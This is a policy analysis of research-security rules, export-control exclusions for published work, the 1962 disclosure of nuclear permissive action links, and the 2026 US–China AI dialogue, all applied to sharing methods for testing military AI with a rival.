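The universities' main published objections concern the SAFE Research Act, an earlier proposal that Congress left out of the fiscal 2026 defence act. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, and its counterpart for public universities wrote to Congress that the proposal would set back American research. They also argued that existing disclosure requirements "are working" and that the proposal duplicated and sometimes contradicted them, according to AIP. STM and AAP (2025), two publishers' associations, warned that the proposal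 would damage the open exchange of knowledge on which science depends.

Many of these objections would apply to the SIRA Act too, but both sides are mostly predicting its effects. *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (National Academies, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's Jason Day told a workshop there was an urgent need to understand the impact of research security policies.

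Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, supports stronger security, but he said that agencies' replies to his questions revealed "significant confusion about expectations, timelines, and enforcement". A single standard could reduce that confusion. In the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Submits Statement for the Record*, he also warned agencies against unnecessary burdens and conflicting requirements.

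### Have the rules reduced publication?

None of these measures makes a published paper harder for a Chinese reader to obtain, but they can affect which papers get written. If an American and a Chinese laboratory stop working together, each may publish less, or they may publish separately what they would have written jointly.

The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney studied 1.4 million papers and found that joint AI publication by American and Chinese researchers peaked in 2019. The Pentagon's 2025 and 2026 measures therefore can't have started the decline. American researchers also blame visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that began under the first Trump administration and ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage.

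The interviews suggest that researchers avoid more than the law forbids. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said people worried about whether they should even give talks at Chinese universities. Another professor, whose work is public, limited his contact with Chinese counterparts to avoid scrutiny. A few interviews can't show how common this is. Fewer conversations would mainly reduce the exchange of tacit knowledge.

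A better test would compare joint papers involving listed and unlisted Chinese universities. In an invented example, American papers with the listed universities fall from 200 a year to 120, while those with similar unlisted ones fall from 200 to 170. The listed group's additional loss of 50 papers would be a rough estimate of the ban's effect. If frightened researchers also avoided unlisted universities, the estimate would be too low. Research often takes a year or more to appear, so the papers would also have to be recent enough to reflect the new rules.

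China's total output has continued to grow. Of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, 40% had a corresponding author based in China, double the share in 2020. American restrictions on partnerships evidently haven't stopped Chinese computer scientists from publishing in American outlets.

### What conferences may refuse

American sanctions can limit publication directly, because peer review, editing and publishing count as services. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference run by an American foundation, therefore can't accept papers from anyone on the Treasury Department's main sanctions list, or from their representatives and affiliates. The conference's current rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, allows submissions from institutions that aren't on that list, so a university on the Section 1286 list can still submit a paper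 unless it is also under those sanctions.

In March 2026 the NeurIPS handbook appeared to exclude many more Chinese institutions than the organisers intended, including companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, because it linked to a government search tool that covered a much broader set of restrictions. The organisers corrected the handbook four days later. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and said its policy matched those of other international conferences.

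The China Computer Federation had already urged researchers not to submit papers or review for the conference, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The China Association for Science and Technology had also stopped taking applications for funding to attend and said it wouldn't count NeurIPS 2026 papers when evaluating scientists. It kept that policy after the apology. One Chinese scientist who had helped to run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues wouldn't submit papers because they feared for their careers.

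Governments may take an interest in conference attendance even when no sanctions apply. An amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that didn't become law would have required applicants for certain federal research awards to disclose conference participation over the previous five years, among other academic ties.

Excluding a Chinese military laboratory from a conference does little to stop it from learning American methods, because its staff can read the papers online. Both its staff and American researchers lose the questions and conversations around the presentations, and if the laboratory doesn't publish elsewhere, the Americans also lose its paper. Chinese researchers presented more papers at NeurIPS in 2025 than American ones did, so American readers could lose more published work from a broad exclusion than Chinese readers would.

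## Can a government publish what it may not hand to a rival?

A government often can, if the material is unclassified, officials clear it for release and anyone may read it. American export rules generally do not restrict published information, even when a rival reads it. In 1962 the United States used a public speech to tell the Soviet Union how it controlled its nuclear weapons. Governments can share methods of testing military AI in the same way, though this works less well when the reader has questions.

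### The speech in Ann Arbor

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American controls on the use of nuclear weapons in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He probably spoke at the International Arms Control Symposium, where Senator Hubert Humphrey delivered *Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament* (1962) on 20 December. Press articles accompanied McNaughton's speech, and diplomats then pointed Soviet officials to it. In 1963 the subject came up at Pugwash, a series of unofficial meetings between scientists from both blocs.

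The coded locks, or permissive action links (PALs), were very new when McNaughton described them, and the United States had only recently decided to extend their use. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains papers from May and June of that year on a crash programme to fit them to weapons in Europe.

Accounts differ on how much the Americans disclosed. Bucknall and colleagues write that the Americans shared basic designs, while Ding describes a rough explanation that left the engineering to the Soviets. A public speech fits Ding's version better, because Moscow could learn from it that such locks existed and that Washington thought them worth having, without learning how to build one.

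China could have read the same speech, but it still asked for American help with PALs in 1982, so twenty years of public discussion evidently hadn't given the Chinese everything they wanted.

### Did Moscow act on what it heard?

The Soviet Union eventually had such locks. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, required special codes from the leadership to fire. But that report came almost 29 years after the speech, and other events in those years could have led to the locks.

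The Soviet Union seems to have been in no hurry to put locks on its nuclear weapons. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that it introduced blocking devices "much later" than its early nuclear weapons and paid little attention to command procedures during the 1960s. He gives no date for the first locks and warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary.

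The Soviet Union had less need of warhead locks at first, because a special directorate of the defence ministry kept most warheads in storage and the early missiles stood on duty without warheads. In the second half of the 1960s, crews began to take custody of silo missiles with the warheads already installed, which made locks more useful regardless of what the Americans had said about theirs.

The Cuban missile crisis provides another explanation. On 26 October 1962, General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, asked Moscow for authority to prepare tactical nuclear missiles in case American troops invaded. Moscow refused. The weapons had no technical safeguards to stop Pliev from going ahead anyway, though he would have needed the cooperation of troops along the chain of command. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, counts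 the need for such safeguards among the clear lessons of the crisis, but calls his conclusions tentative because the most important documents are in Moscow.

Pliev's request came less than two months before McNaughton's speech, so timing can't separate the two explanations. Nor can the fact that the locks eventually appeared. Suppose a historian starts out thinking it equally likely that the American disclosure mattered and that it didn't. If it mattered, the chance of Soviet locks by 1991 might be 95%. If it didn't, the chance might still be 80%, given Cuba and the silos. Learning that the locks existed would then raise the historian's confidence in the disclosure's influence only from 50% to

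0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%.

A Soviet design document that cited the speech, or a lock with recognisably American features, would be much better evidence. The little known about the hardware suggests that Soviet engineers also had their own ideas. According to the Los Angeles Times, Soviet missiles carried explosive charges to destroy them after an accidental launch, while American missiles carried such charges only on test flights.

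The locks also couldn't stop people who had the codes. During the attempted coup of August 1991, three senior Soviet commanders agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. One expert the newspaper quoted found it unsettling that so much had depended on these commanders.

A rival may also disbelieve a public statement. The Soviet Union declared in 1982 that it would not use nuclear weapons first, and Podvig notes that the announcement met with considerable scepticism. A published test method is easier to verify, because a Chinese engineer who suspects a trick can run it on a recogniser with known faults and see whether it finds them.

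### What the export rules leave out

An American official who wanted to teach the PLA a testing method directly would face arms-export rules, limits on military contacts, restrictions on spending and political barriers. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says strategic competition has derailed official engagement with China even on nuclear security, for which the two governments opened a joint centre outside Beijing ten years ago.

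The Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civil and military uses. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in the text current to August 2026, unclassified technology or software generally falls outside the regulations once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, as is placing it in a public library or distributing it without limits at a conference that the interested public can generally attend.

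The exclusion applies even before publication, so an author may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. This would cover a Pentagon engineer who submitted a paper on testing recognisers to a journal with a Chinese reviewer, but not one who emailed the paper to a PLA test range and asked the staff to keep it private.

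A closed meeting probably wouldn't count as publication either. In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations held unofficial talks on nuclear security, similar to the Pugwash meetings of scientists, with participants from research centres and technical institutes. If an American at such a meeting described an unpublished test method to several Chinese experts, the method wouldn't become public until someone released it.

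The rule has two exceptions. Some encryption software stays controlled after publication unless its source code meets further conditions. Certain files for making firearms also stay controlled if they are "ready for insertion into a computer numerically controlled machine tool". The second exception distinguishes a file that a machine can use immediately from an article explaining how something works. No similar exception covers a ready-to-print camouflage pattern, although a pattern designed for a military vehicle might come under the arms rules instead.

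Those rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, are likely to matter more for a method written for weapons. They have a separate exclusion for information in the "public domain", but a release may need government approval before it qualifies. If a contractor posts a controlled report online, the report may therefore still be controlled. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* lists journal articles, open conferences and unrestricted websites among the ways information may qualify, but cautions that this depends on the circumstances and on which regulations apply.

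An author whose paper falls outside the export rules must still meet any other obligations. Older guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the example of a scientist whose Energy Department grant requires clearance before publication. The export regulations didn't apply to the paper, but the scientist could face administrative, civil or criminal penalties under other laws for publishing it in breach of the grant. A Pentagon tester who skipped the department's own review would have a similar problem.

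### How a test method could become public

Suppose Pentagon testers write 40 pages on how to spot a faulty robustness test, such as the one in which rounding hid a recogniser's weakness. They include the results for a particular drone, which passed a faulty test and then missed most vehicles at dusk.

The testers would first separate the method from the results, because the dusk figures could otherwise keep all 40 pages from being published. They can put the figures in a removable annex and illustrate the method with an invented recogniser. They should also check the illustration for real details, because an image size or viewing angle copied from the drone could reveal something about its camera.

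Next, the testers would decide how to mark each part. If the method relies only on general principles, they could propose distribution statement A, which allows public release. The annex would need a more restrictive statement and might need to be classified.

The main text would then go to security reviewers, who might ask for cuts if, for example, it described a decoy that the Pentagon knew about only from intelligence. Once they approved the text, the office could post the method on a public website.

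The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook on testing AI shows how well publication can work as a way of sharing with a rival. A Chinese website listed it within weeks, faster than officials could have negotiated an exchange, though there is no sign that the Pentagon meant it for Chinese readers.

Security review is designed to prevent harmful releases, so a reviewer has little reason to argue that releasing a document would make a rival's drone less likely to hit a bus. If a government wants to use publication to make a rival's weapons safer, some other official has to make that case. McNaughton was a senior Pentagon official with an interest in arms control, which probably helped, but someone who writes a test manual may have no such ally.

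### When the reader writes back

A PLA engineer who tries the method may find that her recogniser passes every check and still misses trucks in snow. She could ask the American authors why. They could reply by quoting a paragraph from the manual, which is already public. But if they look at her results and suggest a better test, they may be providing a controlled service, because they would be helping a foreign military with a weapon.

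*Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from COGR, an association of research universities, reproduces export rules under which technology could be released without any document changing hands. An oral exchange could count as a release, and so could applying knowledge or experience gained in the United States to a problem abroad. That text is 25 years old, so lawyers would have to check the current wording.

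The authors could instead publish an answer for everybody, perhaps as a chapter on snow in the next edition, after another security review. This would be slow, and the answer would have to leave out the engineer's own images and hit rates. She might also be unwilling to ask, since by asking she would tell the Americans where her drone fails. Publication therefore suits a device or method that a reader can use without much help.

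### Is publication a way round Congress?

Suppose Congress bars the Pentagon from giving PLA officers a course on testing AI, and the Pentagon then posts a video of the course online. The release might be lawful, because no American has met a Chinese officer. A member of Congress could still object that the Pentagon had done what the law was meant to stop.

Whether that objection is fair depends on who else needed the course. If American contractors and allied forces had been asking for it, the Pentagon would have had good reason to publish it even if China had no military drones. But if the lecturer spoke Mandarin and worked through questions that the PLA had sent, the public website would be little more than a way to deliver the course to the PLA. Officials who used it that way would risk losing that option, since Congress could restrict publication on the whole subject.

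Defenders of publication can reply that publishing research is easier to supervise than transferring it privately. Legislators, journalists and American engineers can read the same papers the PLA reads, and an engineer who finds a mistake can report it. For a private exchange, outsiders usually have to rely on accounts from the participants, who may disagree, as the American and Chinese governments did over their nuclear laboratories' contacts in the 1990s.

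This is a good argument for preferring publication when either route would carry the same material. It is a weaker argument for releasing something risky, because most of the scrutiny comes after the release, when nobody can take the document back. The Pentagon learned this in 2026, when it tried to withdraw its old test reports. Showing sensitive releases to the relevant congressional committees in advance would help, but would also delay them.

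The risk can also grow after a sensible decision. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody finds a harmful use for a method, the chance that somebody finds one within 20 years is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). A government that shares a method privately can at least stop sending updates and advice, though it can't make the recipient forget what it has learned.

A government that shares research privately also chooses who receives it, whereas publication reaches every army and armed group with an internet connection. McNaughton could accept that wider reach because knowing that a bomb has a coded lock doesn't help a thief open it. A description of a monitor that keeps drones inside a permitted area is similarly safe to release. A collection of decoys that fool common recognisers is less safe, because a militia could copy them in an afternoon.

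## Does open research make official sharing redundant, safer or more significant?

Open research has all three effects, but on different kinds of knowledge. If American officials gave the PLA a testing manual that anyone can download, doing so would be nearly redundant and would cause little harm. Sharing test data and promises about how a military will use its weapons becomes more significant, because a rival can't get them from a journal. The US–China talks on AI that began in September 2026 could include some of this sharing, but no published terms establish whether the talks cover military systems.

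### Three arguments about one meeting

Suppose American testers meet Chinese ones to discuss target-recognition software. The Americans could offer the Pentagon's public guidebook, advice on which of its checks find the most faults, a table of hits and misses for a retired drone, and a promise that a person will approve every attack. American law might forbid some of this, but the list helps show where each argument applies.

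Official sharing is redundant if officials will give a rival only what they would also publish, somebody has already published most of it, and the rival can find and use it without help. All three conditions are close to true of the guidebook, which reached a Chinese website within weeks. They are less true of the advice, because much of it may be tacit knowledge and because officials might tell one government how they caught a dangerous fault without wanting militias to read about it.

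The argument that sharing is safer assumes that officials keep to public material, that the rival could have used this material anyway, and that the conversation doesn't lead anyone to reveal more. Even then, the meeting might make the rival more likely to use what it could already read. Let q₀ be the chance that it uses a method without the meeting and q₁ the chance with it. If the method's use would benefit the United States by B, through fewer accidents, and cost it V, through a stronger rival, the meeting is worth

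(q₁ − q₀)(B − V).

If the method were secret, q₀ would be 0, and a meeting that raised the chance of use to 0.6 would be worth 0.6(B − V). If the method is public and the rival already has a 0.3 chance of using it, the same meeting is worth 0.3(B − V). Publication therefore halves both the harm and the good that the meeting can do. It doesn't change whether B is larger than V, so officials still have to decide whether they want the rival to use the method.

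The argument that official sharing becomes more significant also starts from the fact that general methods are public. Officials who want to give a rival something new can offer only sensitive material, commitments, and evidence that their military follows its published rules. The guidebook describes how testers should work. An American tester could show that it has some effect in practice by describing a real programme that stopped because it failed a check.

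Official sharing can be significant and still be unwise. The PLA could use the table for the retired drone to learn how to hide trucks from the drone's successor, if both use similar software.

The three conclusions are compatible because they can apply to different kinds of official sharing. Handing over the guidebook is redundant and fairly safe, while the promise is significant because only a government can make it. The advice is harder to classify because it might help the PLA a great deal even though every check it mentions is public. Officials who assume that public subjects are always safe to discuss could therefore give away more than they intended.

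### Do the missing pieces add up or multiply?

How much officially sharing data or advice matters depends on how the kinds of assurance knowledge combine. In an illustration with invented numbers, a rival can get 90% each of the principles, methods and tools it needs without official help, but 20% of the test data and 30% of the working practice.

The average of the scores measures the rival's overall position if each kind helps independently of the others, but the product is a better measure if each kind is useless without the others. The table shows how both measures change when one score improves.

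| Change | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.044 |
| Data rise from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.087 |
| Practice rises from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.073 |
| Tools rise from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.049 |

Doubling the data raises the average, used in the additive model, by about 6%, but it doubles the product, used in the multiplicative model. If the additive model is right, a rival that can read everything in public is already well over halfway to what it needs, and official sharing adds little. Under the multiplicative model, the same rival has almost nothing that works, and officially sharing a small amount of data or practice could help it more than another hundred papers.

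The product exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because multiplying five fractions gives a small number even when most of them are high. Taking its fifth root puts it on the same scale as the average. Doubling the data then raises the root from 0.53 to 0.61, an increase of 15% instead of 100%. The doubling of the product is still meaningful if each score is the independent chance that the rival has enough of that kind, and the rival needs enough of all five to succeed. Its chance of success would then rise from 4.4% to 8.7%.

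An experiment could help to show which model is closer. Researchers could plant 40 faults in a recogniser and ask several test teams, some experienced and some not, to find them with and without a good set of test images. Suppose the inexperienced teams find 10 faults on average without the images and 14 with them, and the experienced teams find 20 without them. If knowledge adds up, the images should help the experienced teams find four more, or 24. If it multiplies, they should find 40% more, or 28. The researchers would need enough teams to tell 24 from 28 reliably.

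There is some evidence for both models. Nobody built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, which fits the multiplicative model, since a laser with one bad part doesn't work. But assurance can be partial. A team that knows only how to test a recogniser in fog can still find the faults that fog causes, so the additive model is probably closer for individual checks. The multiplicative model seems to work better for the final decision to field a weapon, because one serious gap in the evidence can make the rest of it misleading.

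Both models obscure a difficulty with sharing data. The PLA needs to know how its own recogniser performs through its own cameras, and footage from an American drone may be of little help with that. Shared data would have to be unusually relevant to double the data score. Pictures of civilian buses in bad weather, taken with a common commercial camera, would be an example, but they would also be among the least sensitive pictures the Pentagon has.

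### What a meeting adds to a public text

Official contact can direct a rival's attention to particular papers. A Chinese test team that picked 20 of the year's roughly 3,200 papers on attacks and defences at random would have less than a 1% chance of trying any particular one. Real teams choose more sensibly, but an American tester who recommended five papers could still save a team months. The tester would also be hinting at which faults the Americans worry about in their own weapons.

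Official sharing can also add an endorsement. A PLA engineer who reads the guidebook may wonder whether the Pentagon follows its own advice, or she may believe in a test that her superiors consider a waste of money. If both governments have endorsed the test, she can make a better case for funding it. The 1962 speech on nuclear locks probably carried more weight because a senior Pentagon official gave it.

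Both sides have to agree on terms, because each can publish a definition that the other doesn't adopt. The United States and China might promise to tell each other about AI "incidents", for example. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether an incident means a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer the call at each end. If a drone strays across a border and one government counts it as an incident while the other calls it a navigation error and doesn't report it, the first will think the second is hiding something.

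Finally, officials can answer questions about the guidebook, though comments on a Chinese recogniser's results might amount to a controlled service.

RAND argues for early contact between the two governments, even in meetings that only repeat points of agreement, because the governments might need the resulting trust if an autonomous military system failed during a crisis. That argument doesn't depend on how much research is public.

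### Which subjects carry the least risk?

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas in which rivals might work together on AI safety in general. They ask whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide, help one rival catch up with or overtake the other, expose sensitive information, or give somebody a chance to do harm. The table summarises their main concerns and the limits they see on each.

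| Area | Main concerns | What limits the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a partner could build in a way to fake compliance | The two sides can check only claims that both already know about |
| Protocols and best practices | Governments could steer the text to suit themselves | The text records shared knowledge, and nobody needs access to an AI system |
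| Infrastructure | A partner could use shared computers to build harmful systems, or tamper with shared software | General evaluation software needn't reveal anything about national systems |
| Evaluations | Techniques for getting a model's best performance could also improve the model | Partners can choose less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

They judge verification mechanisms and protocols "less-challenging" than the other two, but they don't claim to have found the most suitable areas, and they don't compare the benefits.

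That omission matters because an area can be low-risk when little happens in it. Protocols are safe to discuss because the knowledge in them is already shared, which also makes sharing them nearly redundant. Bucknall and colleagues also concede that politics can dominate the drafting of protocols and make them less scientific.

Verification is more promising because it can confirm claims, which publication can't. Verification here means any technical way of checking a claim about an AI system, not only mathematical proof. For example, an army might claim that the recogniser in its drones is the version that passed its tests. It could give a rival the cryptographic hash of the tested file, and an inspector could later compare this with the hash of the file on a drone. The hash wouldn't reveal the model's weights.

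But the inspector would have to trust the device that calculated the hash, and the army could install another recogniser as soon as she left. She might also see the drone's camera and circuit boards. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such mechanisms in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a hidden flaw, so the two sides could use open research to make an official exchange more trustworthy. They cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for limiting what an inspector sees. It let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

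RAND would probably be more cautious about verification. In January 2025 it advised favouring protocols and incident reporting over technical subjects, out of concern that methods for making AI safer often make it more capable too. For instance, a test of whether a model can help with cyber attacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. RAND adds that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

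RAND also answers the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will discover the same techniques anyway. It accepts that they probably will, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be valuable. This is a good reason to withhold an unpublished technique, but not to avoid discussing one that both sides can download, because publication has already ended the lead. For military assurance, it therefore seems more useful to separate public from unpublished material than to separate technical from non-technical subjects, as RAND does.

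An incident report that a drone attacked the wrong truck is of little use to other testers unless it explains why. But adding that the recogniser was 91% confident at dusk would reveal a technical weakness that an enemy could exploit. Bucknall and colleagues propose that rivals start with a common definition of an incident and rules on what each report should contain. Officials could agree on both without exchanging any military reports.

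RAND's other warning, that safety improvements can encourage riskier behavior, applies to every area in the table, including protocols. Better seatbelts and brakes can encourage people to drive faster. American officials feared that coded locks would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk. The same could happen with drones. If a drone attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 flights, 10,000 flights produce about ten such attacks. If better testing halves the rate but leads the owner to fly three times as often, there will be about 15. Whether owners behave this way is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a military that holds back its drones because it distrusts them and one that is short of drones.

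### What the US–China dialogue has done

The Chinese and US governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it. At their summit later that month, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to open a channel for AI incidents (Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026)). The Trump administration calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using its preferred term for AI.

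The public agenda for the US-China AI dialogue overlaps with assurance. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the talks to cover how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Bessent has also mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible later topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

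Much of the material on testing commercial models is already public, so the exchange that Bessent described could be largely redundant. The incident channel would add more, because if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing couldn't tell from published papers whether Washington had ordered it.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that before the channel can work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing them on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

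Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese account says only that the two countries should keep AI under human control and mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

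Only governments can make this kind of commitment, and it goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it is very loose. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. In an operation with 200 drone strikes, that is the difference between one human decision and 200. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

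The understanding also does not require any testing. An army could have an officer approve every strike and still give her a target-recognition system that confuses buses with tanks at dusk.

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself will cover military systems. Bessent presented the understanding as a result of the presidents' meeting, not of the dialogue. Economic officials led the September round, and the subjects announced since then mostly concern commercial models and non-state groups. This suggests that weapons aren't a main subject, but a broad definition of "incident" could still include a military accident. Bessent also wanted to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command", which could apply to armies as well as companies.

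聯合新聞網 reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November. A written definition of "incident" that expressly included or excluded military systems would settle much of the question. Attendance by defence officials would be weaker evidence, since they might be there only to discuss attacks on military networks.
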